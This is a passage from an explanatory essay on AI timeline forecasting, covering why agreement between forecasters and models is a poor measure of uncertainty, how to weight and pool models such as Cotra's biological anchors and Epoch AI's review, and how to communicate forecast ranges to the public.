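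A deliberate pause in AI development would be such a common shock. If there is a 20% chance of a pause that would delay all three dates in the invented example by five years, the total variance rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4 and the average date moves one year later, but the spread remains nine years. The AI Futures Project's forecasts all leave out such a pause, so the gaps between them contain no information about its probability.

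Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, later found a similar result in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters from 1999 to 2018, where disagreement was generally a poor proxy for uncertainty. The strength of the link depended on the variable, the horizon, the measure of dispersion, and whether disagreement was calculated from the point forecasts or from the means of the forecasters' probability distributions. Forecasters' uncertainty moved with uncertainty about government policy, while their disagreement moved more closely with the volatility that financial markets expected.

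Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, used the same survey, with data up to 2026, to study the forecasters' own uncertainty. The survey asks for probabilities as well as point forecasts, so this uncertainty can be measured directly. When forecasters expected inflation below the central bank's 2% target, the average variance of their individual distributions did not depend on how far below it was. Above the target, that variance rose by 0.86 squared percentage points for each additional percentage point of expected inflation.

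### Agreement among AI advisers

An investment research company recently had the same problem with AI systems. Its platform prompts versions of Google's Gemini to predict asset prices from seven perspectives, such as looking for accounting problems or following economic cycles. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, compared 928 of these joint forecasts, covering 232 assets over about three months each, with the actual prices.

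The seven advisers agreed more about assets whose prices moved little, and those are easier for anyone to forecast. In the quarter of cases where their forecasts were closest together, the average forecast missed the actual return by 10.31 percentage points, compared with 21.05 in the quarter where they were furthest apart. A forecast of no price change had similar errors in the same two groups, 9.89 and 21.15 points. Over all 928 cases, the advisers' average error was 15.15 points, slightly worse than the 14.99 points for predicting no change.

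A measure of past price swings was a better guide to which assets were easy to forecast than agreement between models was. Forecasts for the quarter of assets with the calmest prices had an average error of 7.97 points, but nearly all of this advantage disappeared when Ramdowar left out the first of the four batches.

The study covers a single system over four overlapping periods in 2026. The advisers' typical forecast was about 3 points from zero, so their errors could not differ much from those of a no-change forecast. Ramdowar founded the company that sells the platform, but the result is unflattering to it, so the commercial interest gives little reason for doubt. No such test is possible for AI arrival dates, because there are no past arrivals to score. Even so, the study shows that a link between agreement and accuracy can reflect how hard the question is rather than how much the forecasters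 know.

### Three methods with one answer

The AI Futures Project's August update dated the Automated Coder in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo was struck by this independent agreement, became somewhat more confident and narrowed the final forecast slightly.

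This point has some merit, because the methods use different measurements and could have given different dates. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters without working out the results in advance, so he is unlikely to have tuned them deliberately.

However, the three methods are far from independent. Each one only estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The same model then calculates when a company will have that much, using the same assumptions about chips, researchers and the speed-up from automated research. An error in those assumptions would shift all three dates together.

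The August update corrects errors of this sort. Earlier versions of the model estimated today's rate of progress as if AI were not yet speeding up research, which would increasingly have made the forecasts too early. They also ignored the time needed to train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder look too likely. Neither error would have made the methods disagree, because they all run on the same code.

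The inputs also overlap. To estimate how fast coding uplift is growing, Kokotajlo started with surveys of Anthropic's employees and corrected the result with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The revenue method extrapolates from the same index. One person also chose the parameters for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had already seen results from a simplified uplift model.

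Suppose three methods each have errors with a standard deviation of 24 months. The table shows how far apart their dates would be on average, and how large the error in their mean date would be, for three levels of correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | Average gap between the earliest and latest date | Standard deviation of the average date's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 months | 14 months |
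| 0.8 | 18 months | 22 months |
| 0.95 | 9 months | 24 months |

As the correlation between the methods' errors rises, their estimates get closer together and their average gets less accurate. Methods that share most of their errors should therefore give similar estimates. Nobody knows the correlation for the AI Futures Project's methods, but it is probably high because they share code and a forecaster.

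The revenue method is probably the most independent of the three, and so the best check on the other two, because a company's income has its own sources of error. But readers of the update trusted it least. One pointed out that revenue can keep climbing through trial projects and generous financing while AI improves little.

Agreement between central dates is also a poor guide to how wide each method's own range is. According to a reader quoting the output of the AI Futures Project's model, the uplift method on its own gave a 10% chance of the Automated Coder by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. The other methods nearly matched the October 2027 date, but the uplift method's range around it spans four and a half years.

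### Forecasters who move together

Forecasters also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo read the evidence as showing that (uplift − 1) doubles about every 3.5 months, but he used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who both thought growth was slower. In the simple uplift model, using five months moves the date from November 2027 to May 2028. Deferring to well-informed colleagues may well improve a forecast, but it also brings the forecasts closer together without any new evidence, so the spread shrinks more than the uncertainty does.

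AI forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Greenblatt began 2025 with a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and cut this to about 15% during the year. Metaculus users, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the AI Futures Project also moved their dates later that year. The well-known forecasters who revised their dates between January and April 2026 all moved them earlier. Redwood Research then raised its expectations for software tasks whose results are easy to check, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

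Independent forecasters who read the same good evidence would also move together, so this pattern doesn't prove herding. The AI Futures Project attributes its early 2026 revision partly to a new version of METR's time horizon measurements and to results for the new systems Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Any forecaster who relied on METR's data would have had reason to move in the same direction.

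The spread is a poor measure of uncertainty whichever explanation is correct. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each moved by about as much as they differed from each other, and the difference did not indicate that a shift was coming. Joint revisions of this size give a rough idea of how large the common shocks in Lahiri and Sheng's formula are.

### False disagreement

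Some disagreement arises only because forecasters measure different things, and it makes the spread too wide. Forecasters often use one name for different events, as the varying definitions of AGI show. The same can happen with a single measurement. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% success but only hours or days at 90% success. If one forecaster quoted the first figure and another the second, they would seem to disagree by a factor of hundreds or more, even if they held the same view.

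Careless answers can also distort the spread in surveys. Zarnowitz and Lambros removed 210 faulty replies from their data. In 116 cases the respondent had put 100% on a single range, in 47 the probabilities did not add up to 100%, and in another 47 the respondent had forecast real GNP growth instead of growth in current dollars. That last group was only about 2.6% of the GNP replies, but if the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 point and inflation is 6%, leaving in that many misread replies would raise the standard deviation to about 1.4 points.

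Their professional respondents answered a familiar question about the coming year. Researchers who answer a single survey about the next century have less practice, and some of the AI survey's respondents gave waiting times so long that the average was hundreds of thousands of years.

Other forecasters habitually depart from the consensus. This improves the group's forecast when they have real information, but when they only want to stand out, it widens the spread without adding information. The highest-minus-lowest spread is especially sensitive to both carelessness and contrarianism because a single odd answer can determine it. The between-model variance is less sensitive because each answer counts only in proportion to its weight.

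A spread may be too narrow because forecasters share errors, and too wide because they define the event differently. These distortions can cancel out, but we can't assume that they do. Different definitions are easier to fix, since forecasters can agree on the event before they compare dates. Shared errors are harder to find because they don't show up in the forecasts.

### When the argument may be flawed

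A risk estimate can also be wrong because the whole argument behind it fails. This matters most when the estimated probability is very small, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. When a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the argument in the report is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then:

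P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still gives the catastrophe only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the reader's estimated risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

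The one-in-a-thousand figure may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They write that an argument can fail because of an inadequate theory, an inadequate model or a mistaken calculation. An ordinary comparison of models tests mainly for the second, and models that all rest on the same mistaken theory may agree perfectly.

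Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, an analysis put the chance that it would create dangerous "strange matter", which could convert the Earth into more of itself, at less than two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk estimate. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had used the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. The formula includes the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails because a flawed argument doesn't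 mean that the danger is real.

Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty about an argument could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it. But if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative figure is higher, so doubt about the argument raises it. For the same reason, doubt lowers estimates close to certainty.

For most AI estimates the effect is smaller. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so AI risk is not a case of tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous harms. The correction matters mainly for the most sceptical forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If each group's argument has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% when it is, the sceptics' figure rises fivefold to about 0.6%, while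 the concerned group's falls to 18.5%. The ratio between them drops from about 170 to 30.

This calculation would count the chance of error twice if the forecasters had already allowed for being wrong, as careful forecasters often do when they state a personal probability. It applies more clearly to a model's raw output, which cannot include the chance that the model is mistaken.

Further arguments can reduce this remaining risk if they do not fail for the same reasons. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider in which each argument covers the case where the previous ones fail. The first argument is that any black holes would evaporate. The second is that stable black holes would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, so any that cosmic rays created in nature would also have been trapped. The third is that even stable, neutral black holes would grow too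 slowly to matter, or else would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The AI Futures Project's three methods give much less protection, because a mistake in their common model would undermine all three.

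## When is it better to average the models?

A regulator can pay $30 million for a precaution that would prevent a $1 billion loss. One model gives the loss a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If the regulator finds both equally plausible, the average chance is 5.5%, and the precaution saves an expected $55 million, so it is worth buying. The gap between the models doesn't affect the decision, because the expected loss depends only on the average probability:

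Σ w_i × (p_i × L) = (Σ w_i p_i) × L

Here w_i is the weight on model i, p_i is its probability and L is the size of the loss.

The main case for averaging is that anyone who wants the best expected result, and can put a weight on each model, needs only one probability. Cont also quotes a warning from Hoeting and colleagues that analysts become overconfident when they pick one model and proceed as if it had generated the data. He accepts that averaging makes estimates more stable, but prefers a range for managing risk.

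### Learning the weights from data

Bayesian model averaging sets the weights by combining how plausible each model seemed beforehand with how well it predicted the data. If P(M_j) is the prior weight on model j and y is the data, the updated weight is:

P(M_j | y) = p(y | M_j) P(M_j) / Σ_k p(y | M_k) P(M_k)

The averaged forecast of a quantity X is then:

E[X | y] = Σ_j E[X | y, M_j] P(M_j | y)

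The term p(y | M_j) is the probability model j assigned to the data, averaged over all the parameter values it allowed. A model that could have fitted almost any data assigns a low probability to any particular result, so it loses weight to a more specific model whose predictions were right.

Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" method, one of the AI forecasts in Epoch AI's review, works much like this. It treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. It can weight several rules for how quickly failure should lower the chance of success, and update those weights as failures accumulate. In a simplified version, each year since 1956 is one trial, and a rule that starts with a chance of 1 in k gives a chance of 1 in (k + n) after n failures. The table compares three such rules with equal prior weights.

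| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of 64 failures in a row, up to 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of success in the next 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.5% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 39% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 60% | 1.5% |

The updated average is 4.6%, compared with 10% under the prior weights. Sixty-four years of data nearly eliminated the first rule but did not distinguish between the other two, although their forecasts differ by a factor of six.

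Measurements of recent AI systems have the same weakness. In the time horizon example, the last five doublings took 20 months on the exponential curve and 21 months on the mildest superexponential curve. If the measured time were 20 months with a standard error of two months, equal weights would shift only to 53% for the exponential curve and 47% for the superexponential one, even though only the superexponential curve ever reaches an infinite horizon.

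Short-run forecasting questions provide more evidence, but they are few and their outcomes are correlated. Suppose a fast-progress model gives an event a 60% probability and a slow-progress model gives it 40%. If the event happens, the weight on the fast model rises from 50% to 60%. Five such independent results would raise it to 88%, but if one new AI system settles all five questions, the right weight is much closer to 60%.

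The formula also assumes that one of the listed models is true. If none is, more data will push the weight towards the least bad model, and the average will look more certain than it should.

### Arithmetic mean or geometric mean of odds?

Even with agreed weights, there is more than one way to average. The linear pool takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The main alternative converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. For two forecasts with equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their odds.

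| Forecasts | Odds | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 0.0101 and 0.1111 | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 0.0010 and 0.1111 | 5.05% | 1.0% |

If the event would kill 800 million people, the second row gives an expected loss of 40 million lives under one rule and 8 million under the other.

The arithmetic mean is right when the forecasts follow from rival assumptions and exactly one set of assumptions is true. Epoch AI used it to combine models for this reason. The overall chance of AI arriving is the sum, across all the models, of the chance that a model's assumptions hold times the chance of arrival under them. If a sceptical model and one that gives a much higher probability are equally likely to be right, it hardly matters whether the sceptical model gives 1% or 0.1%, because almost all of the combined probability comes from the other model.

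Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds to combine people's overall judgments, which already allow for the chance that any given model is wrong. If one person gives 0.1% and another gives 1%, the first is claiming much stronger evidence against the event, and the geometric mean gives that claim more weight than a simple average would.

The geometric mean of the odds also has the advantage that, when new evidence multiplies every forecaster's odds by the same factor, the result is the same whether the analyst pools before or after the update. Suppose two forecasters start at 1% and 10%, and both learn something that multiplies their odds by five. Their forecasts rise to 4.8% and 35.7%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 14.3% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 22.5% if the analyst pools first and 20.3% if the forecasters update first. Bayesian model averaging removes this discrepancy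 by also raising the weight on the 10% forecaster from 50% to 57%, because the news was less surprising to that forecaster.

But the geometric mean of odds can give inconsistent results when an analyst splits a forecast into time periods. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of arrival by 2030 and 50% by 2040, and another gives 10% and 20%. Pooling the odds for each date gives 3.2% and 33.3%, which leaves 30.1% for the 2030s. Pooling their forecasts for the 2030s directly, 49% and 10%, gives 24.6%. The arithmetic mean gives 29.5% either way.

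In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. The estimates were overall judgments, which favours the geometric mean. However, the groups had spent weeks hearing each other's arguments, so they no longer held separate evidence that an analyst could combine. Their remaining disagreement looks more like one between two rival views of the world, for which the arithmetic mean seems the better fit.

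A linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, as the earlier example with two independent causes showed. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved this for yes-or-no events in 2010. Suppose an event has an even chance, and two forecasters each have a separate source that is right 80% of the time. When both say 80%, the pooled forecast is also 80%. But the two sources together multiply the odds by 4 × 4 = 16, so the event happens 94% of the time in such cases. The geometric mean of the odds also gives 80% here, so switching to it doesn't fix the problem.

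Ranjan and Gneiting proposed adjusting the pooled probability with a formula fitted to past forecasts, but few long-run questions have resolved, so there is little data to fit it to. The adjustment may also be unnecessary. If both forecasters had read the same source, 80% would be correct, and AI forecasters mostly read the same sources.

### The weights in the biological anchors report

Cotra's report is the best-known example of averaging in AI forecasting. It averages several estimates, called anchors, of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Three of the anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as a human brain. They differ in the "horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has helped. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain does from birth to adulthood, and the evolution anchor uses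 the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The weights in the table come from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post on the report, and the median compute for each anchor comes from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Anchor | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
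| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None: every anchor is much too low | – | 10% |

Epoch AI's guide reverses the table's weights for the short and long horizons, giving them 15% and 20% respectively. The table's order also appears in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a critique by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and is probably correct.

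The anchors below the medium horizon have 35% of the weight, and those above it, together with the unassigned 10%, also have 35%, so the middle of the average falls roughly at the medium-horizon anchor. This explains why Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the model's estimates. The other anchors widen the distribution without moving its centre much.

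In his best guess, Hobbhahn put 10% on the lifetime anchor, 24% on the short horizon, 35% on the medium, 17% on the long, 3% on evolution and 1% on the genome. His median was about 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052. His weights are balanced too, with 35% below the medium horizon and 30% above, so most of the 16-year difference must come from his other inputs. He assumed that the efficiency of AI software doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, while Cotra assumed 2 to 3.5. He also used a lower estimate than Cotra's of the computation an AI needs to match a brain.

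Cotra's forecast was too late because it underestimated growth in effective compute. Averaging over its six anchors could not correct this error, however they were weighted, since all six used the same growth assumptions. According to the 2026 review, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold. The largest error was in software efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. At constant growth, crossing 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one, whereas moving the anchor by one order of magnitude changes the date by only one or two years.

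### Epoch AI's weights

Epoch AI averaged over whole models rather than over a single input. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they judged each one's assumptions and method to be essentially accurate, and the group averaged their answers.

| Model | Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | Average weight | Range across staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
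| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Phase transitions (past jumps in economic growth) | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights (the rate of major AI discoveries) | 8% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation (simulating a human brain) | 25% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

The combined forecast gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. The plain weighted average of the table's figures is 29%. The two probably differ because Epoch AI fitted smooth curves to the models before pooling them.

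Epoch AI also pooled five judgment-based forecasts. It weighted the Samotsvety forecasting team at 0.40, Metaculus at 0.23, Cotra's personal forecast at 0.17, Holden Karnofsky's at 0.12 and the 2022 survey of AI researchers at 0.08. This pool gave a 57% probability by 2050 and a median of 2045, 44 years earlier than the median from the pool of models.

Epoch AI warned that its combined dates depended on the weights and even more on the pooling method. For the 2050 probabilities, though, the weights matter more. Applying each staff member's own weights to the table gives results from 16% to 41%. Switching to the geometric mean of odds lowers the models' combined probability from 29% to 24%, and switching to the arithmetic mean leaves the judgments' combined probability at 57%. The pooling rule matters most when some forecasts are very close to 0% or 100%, and few of these forecasts are.

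Averaging made Epoch AI's model-based forecast worse. The 2026 review puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so the biological anchors model's forecast of 2052 was too late, and averaging it with more sceptical models pushed the median to 2089. The models also didn't all forecast the same event. The whole brain emulation model forecasts when it will be possible to simulate a brain, using technology that AI developers may never need. The staff's weights for the five models added up to one, which gave no weight to the possibility that all five were wrong.

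### Mixing methods inside one forecast

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project took a weighted mixture of its three methods for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, with each forecaster choosing their own weights. All of them put the most weight on coding uplift. They thought it was clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder implies than what time horizon or revenue it implies, and they expected uplift to follow a steadier trend than time horizons. According to a reader of the update who quoted the project's website, uplift had a weight of 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast.

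The three methods gave nearly the same median date with Kokotajlo's inputs, so his weights hardly affected the combined median. Weights would matter more for the early and late dates, where methods with similar medians can still differ.

The forecasters then adjusted the mixture by hand. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This has the same effect as giving the mixture 80% of the weight and the other 20% to an unwritten model with chances of 20% and 40%. Cotra left 10% unassigned for a similar reason, but explained its purpose in advance.

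### Are the weights only guesses?

Epoch AI's weights, such as 0.50 and 0.28, came from eight people's opinions, not from measurements. One person gave biological anchors six times as much weight as another did. Epoch AI asked readers not to treat the numbers as exact probabilities. Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the report's estimates as "very much in flux".

Defenders of averaging can answer that every alternative also involves weights. Using a single reference model gives it a weight of 100%, and leaving a model out gives it zero. Decisions also rarely depend on the exact weight. The regulator in the opening example should buy the precaution if the average chance of loss is at least 3%, which requires a weight of at least 22% on the 10% model. Two advisers who gave that model weights of 30% and 80% would disagree about the probability but recommend the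 same action.

Near-duplicate models are a more practical problem. With equal weights, Epoch AI's five models give an average of 20% by 2050. Hobbhahn's version of biological anchors gives about 74%, since its 75% date is around 2052. Adding it as a sixth model raises the average to 29%, although most of its structure comes from biological anchors, which is already included. An analyst can limit this effect by dividing the weight first among families of models and then among the members of each family. Biological anchors and Hobbhahn's version would then share one fifth of the weight, and the average would rise only to 22.5%. Adding an exact copy of one of the five models would not change the average. The analyst still has to decide which models belong to the same family, but that is easier to judge than whether a model is true.

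A commenter on Cotra's announcement raises a different objection, that it would be better for everyone to adjust one good framework, biological anchors, than to average it with other models such as an extrapolation of economic growth. Someone who thinks that data, not computing power, limits AI progress can express that belief in the framework by raising the requirements and changing how fast they fall. This makes disagreements easier to trace, as Lifland's comparison of his parameters with Kokotajlo's showed. But it also means that everyone shares the framework's mistakes, and the error in software efficiency shows how serious a shared mistake can be.

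### Two camps and one number

Averaging can also produce a figure that nobody believes. If one camp expects AI in 2028 and another in 2046, the average date is 2037, which both may consider unlikely. The linear pool avoids this problem because it averages probabilities and so keeps a peak around each camp's date. Reporting only the pool's mean or median reintroduces it.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's August update disagreed about whether its forecasters should merge their views. One said that if the forecasters could not persuade each other, studying their work probably wouldn't change a reader's mind much. Another found it interesting in itself that people with similar information predicted such different speeds.

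Suppose one camp gives an 80% chance of powerful AI by 2030 and the other gives 4%, so the equally weighted average is 42%. A government can prepare fully, partly or not at all. Full preparation costs 36 units whether or not powerful AI arrives by 2030. Partial preparation costs 12 units, plus 50 in damage if powerful AI arrives by 2030. With no preparation, the only cost is 100 units of damage if it arrives by then.

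| Plan | Expected cost at 80% | Expected cost at 42% | Expected cost at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Partial preparation | 52 | 33 | 14 |
| No preparation | 80 | 42 | 4 |

Partial preparation is the cheapest plan at 42%, though neither camp would choose it. The government can still reasonably choose it, because it has to decide now without knowing which camp is right.

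The average is no longer enough if the government can wait for a study to show which camp is right before committing itself. It would then pay 36 units half the time and 4 the other half, or 20 on average, so the study is worth up to 13 units. If both camps had given 42%, the study would be worth nothing because there would be no disagreement to settle. The average is 42% in both cases, so a government that saw only the average could not tell whether to pay for the study.

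## What should a forecaster report?

The government in the last example needed to see the 80% and the 4% as well as the 42% average, and the forecasters could have published all three with almost no extra work. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should show this kind of disagreement. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (Manski, 2019), he calls the usual practice "incredible certitude", in which analysts publish exact predictions, rarely mention uncertainty, and rely on unsupported assumptions and limited data.

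### The argument against a single number

Manski would have analysts publish a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose 70% of the people in a survey reply, and 60% of those say yes. The true share is 42% if everyone else would have said no, and 72% if they would all have said yes. An analyst who reports 60% assumes that nonrespondents would have said yes at the same rate. The range from 42% to 72% doesn't need that assumption. It works much like Cont's range between models.

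Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while strong ones provoke disputes. He says researchers make strong assumptions because science rewards striking findings and the public wants simple answers. One result is "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions.

Manski's main recent example is American climate policy. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five scientists known as contrarians, who wrote that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed. In September the National Academies published a report by sixteen researchers, who found that the evidence of harm had grown stronger and cited no contrarian research. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, objects that mainstream reports stress the damage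 from warming and neglect the cost of cutting emissions, while contrarian reports do the reverse, and neither side puts numbers on the trade-off.

Many scientists would rather pick one hypothesis. Milton Friedman advised choosing among equally well-supported hypotheses by their simplicity and fruitfulness, though he admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary. Manski replies that Friedman never explained why scientists should choose at all, and Manski knows of no good reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. In AI forecasting, simplicity would favour the exponential curve for time horizons. A forecaster who publishes only that curve hides the earlier dates given by superexponential curves, some of which fit the past data almost as well.

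### Climate models

Climate scientists have more experience with this problem. Their many credible models give different forecasts, which they often average with equal weights, a practice called "model democracy". Manski reports that modellers did this partly because they thought policymakers needed a single forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has acknowledged that there is no generally reliable method of weighting the models. Manski and two colleagues proposed in 2021 that scientists stop combining the forecasts and treat their range as unresolved uncertainty.

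Climate economists mostly publish separate estimates of the damage from warming instead of assembling their models into sets, so readers have to find and compare the estimates themselves. Most AI forecasts reach the public the same way.

A range is more useful when readers know where it comes from. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) compared 15 global climate models under three emissions scenarios and split the uncertainty into natural variability, differences between models, and differences between scenarios. As RealClimate (2009) explains, natural variability dominates in the short run, especially for small regions, but averages out over time. The other two sources grow, because small differences between models build up and nobody knows what emissions will be in 50 years.

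The variance in forecasts of AI dates can be split the same way. In the earlier invented example, 61% of the variance came from uncertainty within the three models, 30% from disagreement between them and 9% from a possible pause in AI development. Better research could reduce the disagreement between models, but the uncertainty about a pause depends partly on what governments decide, so a government shouldn't wait for forecasters to resolve it.

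### What readers do with a range

Forecasters often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. Some participants read a plain figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the pooled change in trust compared with the plain figure, in standard deviations.

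| | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust only slightly, while the vague sentence reduced it much more. In a further test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, and the range had no significant effect on trust.

These figures described the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a model spread in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they showed 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some readers also saw a range of 371 to 1,081 from a set of four models. The range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source.

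However, the range barely changed how uncertain readers thought the forecast was. They rated its uncertainty at 3.94 on a seven-point scale with the range and 3.99 without it. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling or halving the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. A range may preserve trust partly because many readers take little notice of it, so a forecaster should also say in words whether the range is wide.

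Readers can also see a spread between models as a conflict. "Between 2028 and 2046" may mean that two forecasters both give that whole range, or that one expects 2028 and the other 2046. In three studies, Smithson (1999), *Conflict aversion*, found that people generally prefer two vague sources that agree to two precise ones that contradict each other, and find the contradictory sources less credible. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, got similar results from 100 adults who considered choices such as buying a new medicine. Two bloggers either both gave the medicine a 30% to 70% success rate, or one gave 30% and the other 70%. Participants trusted the bloggers less and had weaker preferences when the figures conflicted.

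The effect may be smaller for forecasts of disaster. When the outcome was bad, Smithson's participants were almost evenly split between conflicting and vague sources.

Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, tested mixtures of conflict and vagueness by giving 130 students two experts' forecasts of sea-level rise over 50 years. Together, the two forecasts always ranged from 10 to 40 inches.

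| The two forecasts, in inches | Average confidence (1 to 7) | Average width of the range students thought likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10–40 and 10–40 | 4.28 | 23.3 inches |
| 10 and 40 | 3.78 | 21.7 inches |
| 10–25 and 25–40 | 3.98 | 20.1 inches |

Students narrowed the range in every case, and narrowed it most when the experts were both vague and in conflict. In a second study with 937 people, the differences in confidence were smaller. Participants rated overlapping ranges about the same as agreement, and non-overlapping ranges about the same as conflict. A forecaster who publishes each model's range as well as its median can therefore make a disagreement look less like a contradiction, if the ranges overlap.

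It also made no significant difference to the students whether the two experts used the same climate model or different ones. Readers may therefore give two AI forecasts that share most of their code as much credit as two independent ones, unless the forecaster points out the shared code.

Hiding a disagreement is also risky. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a randomised trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines. Announcing a result with certainty had some benefits at first, but unwarranted certainty did damage once people met conflicting information. People who follow AI forecasts will meet conflicting information, because leading forecasters revise their dates every few months.

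### What AI forecasters publish

Epoch AI's review listed each model's answer and the weights each staff member gave the models. Readers could see a spread of 39 percentage points in the chance of transformative AI by 2050, and anyone who disliked the average could apply other weights.

The AI Futures Project published each forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the Automated Coder, so readers can subtract to find the spread between forecasters. To find the spread between its three methods, they first have to look up each method's separate result.

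Readers of the AI researcher survey can compare the answers about tasks with those about occupations. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Adamczewski's code is open to everyone, so readers can also try other ways of combining the answers, though few will run the code.

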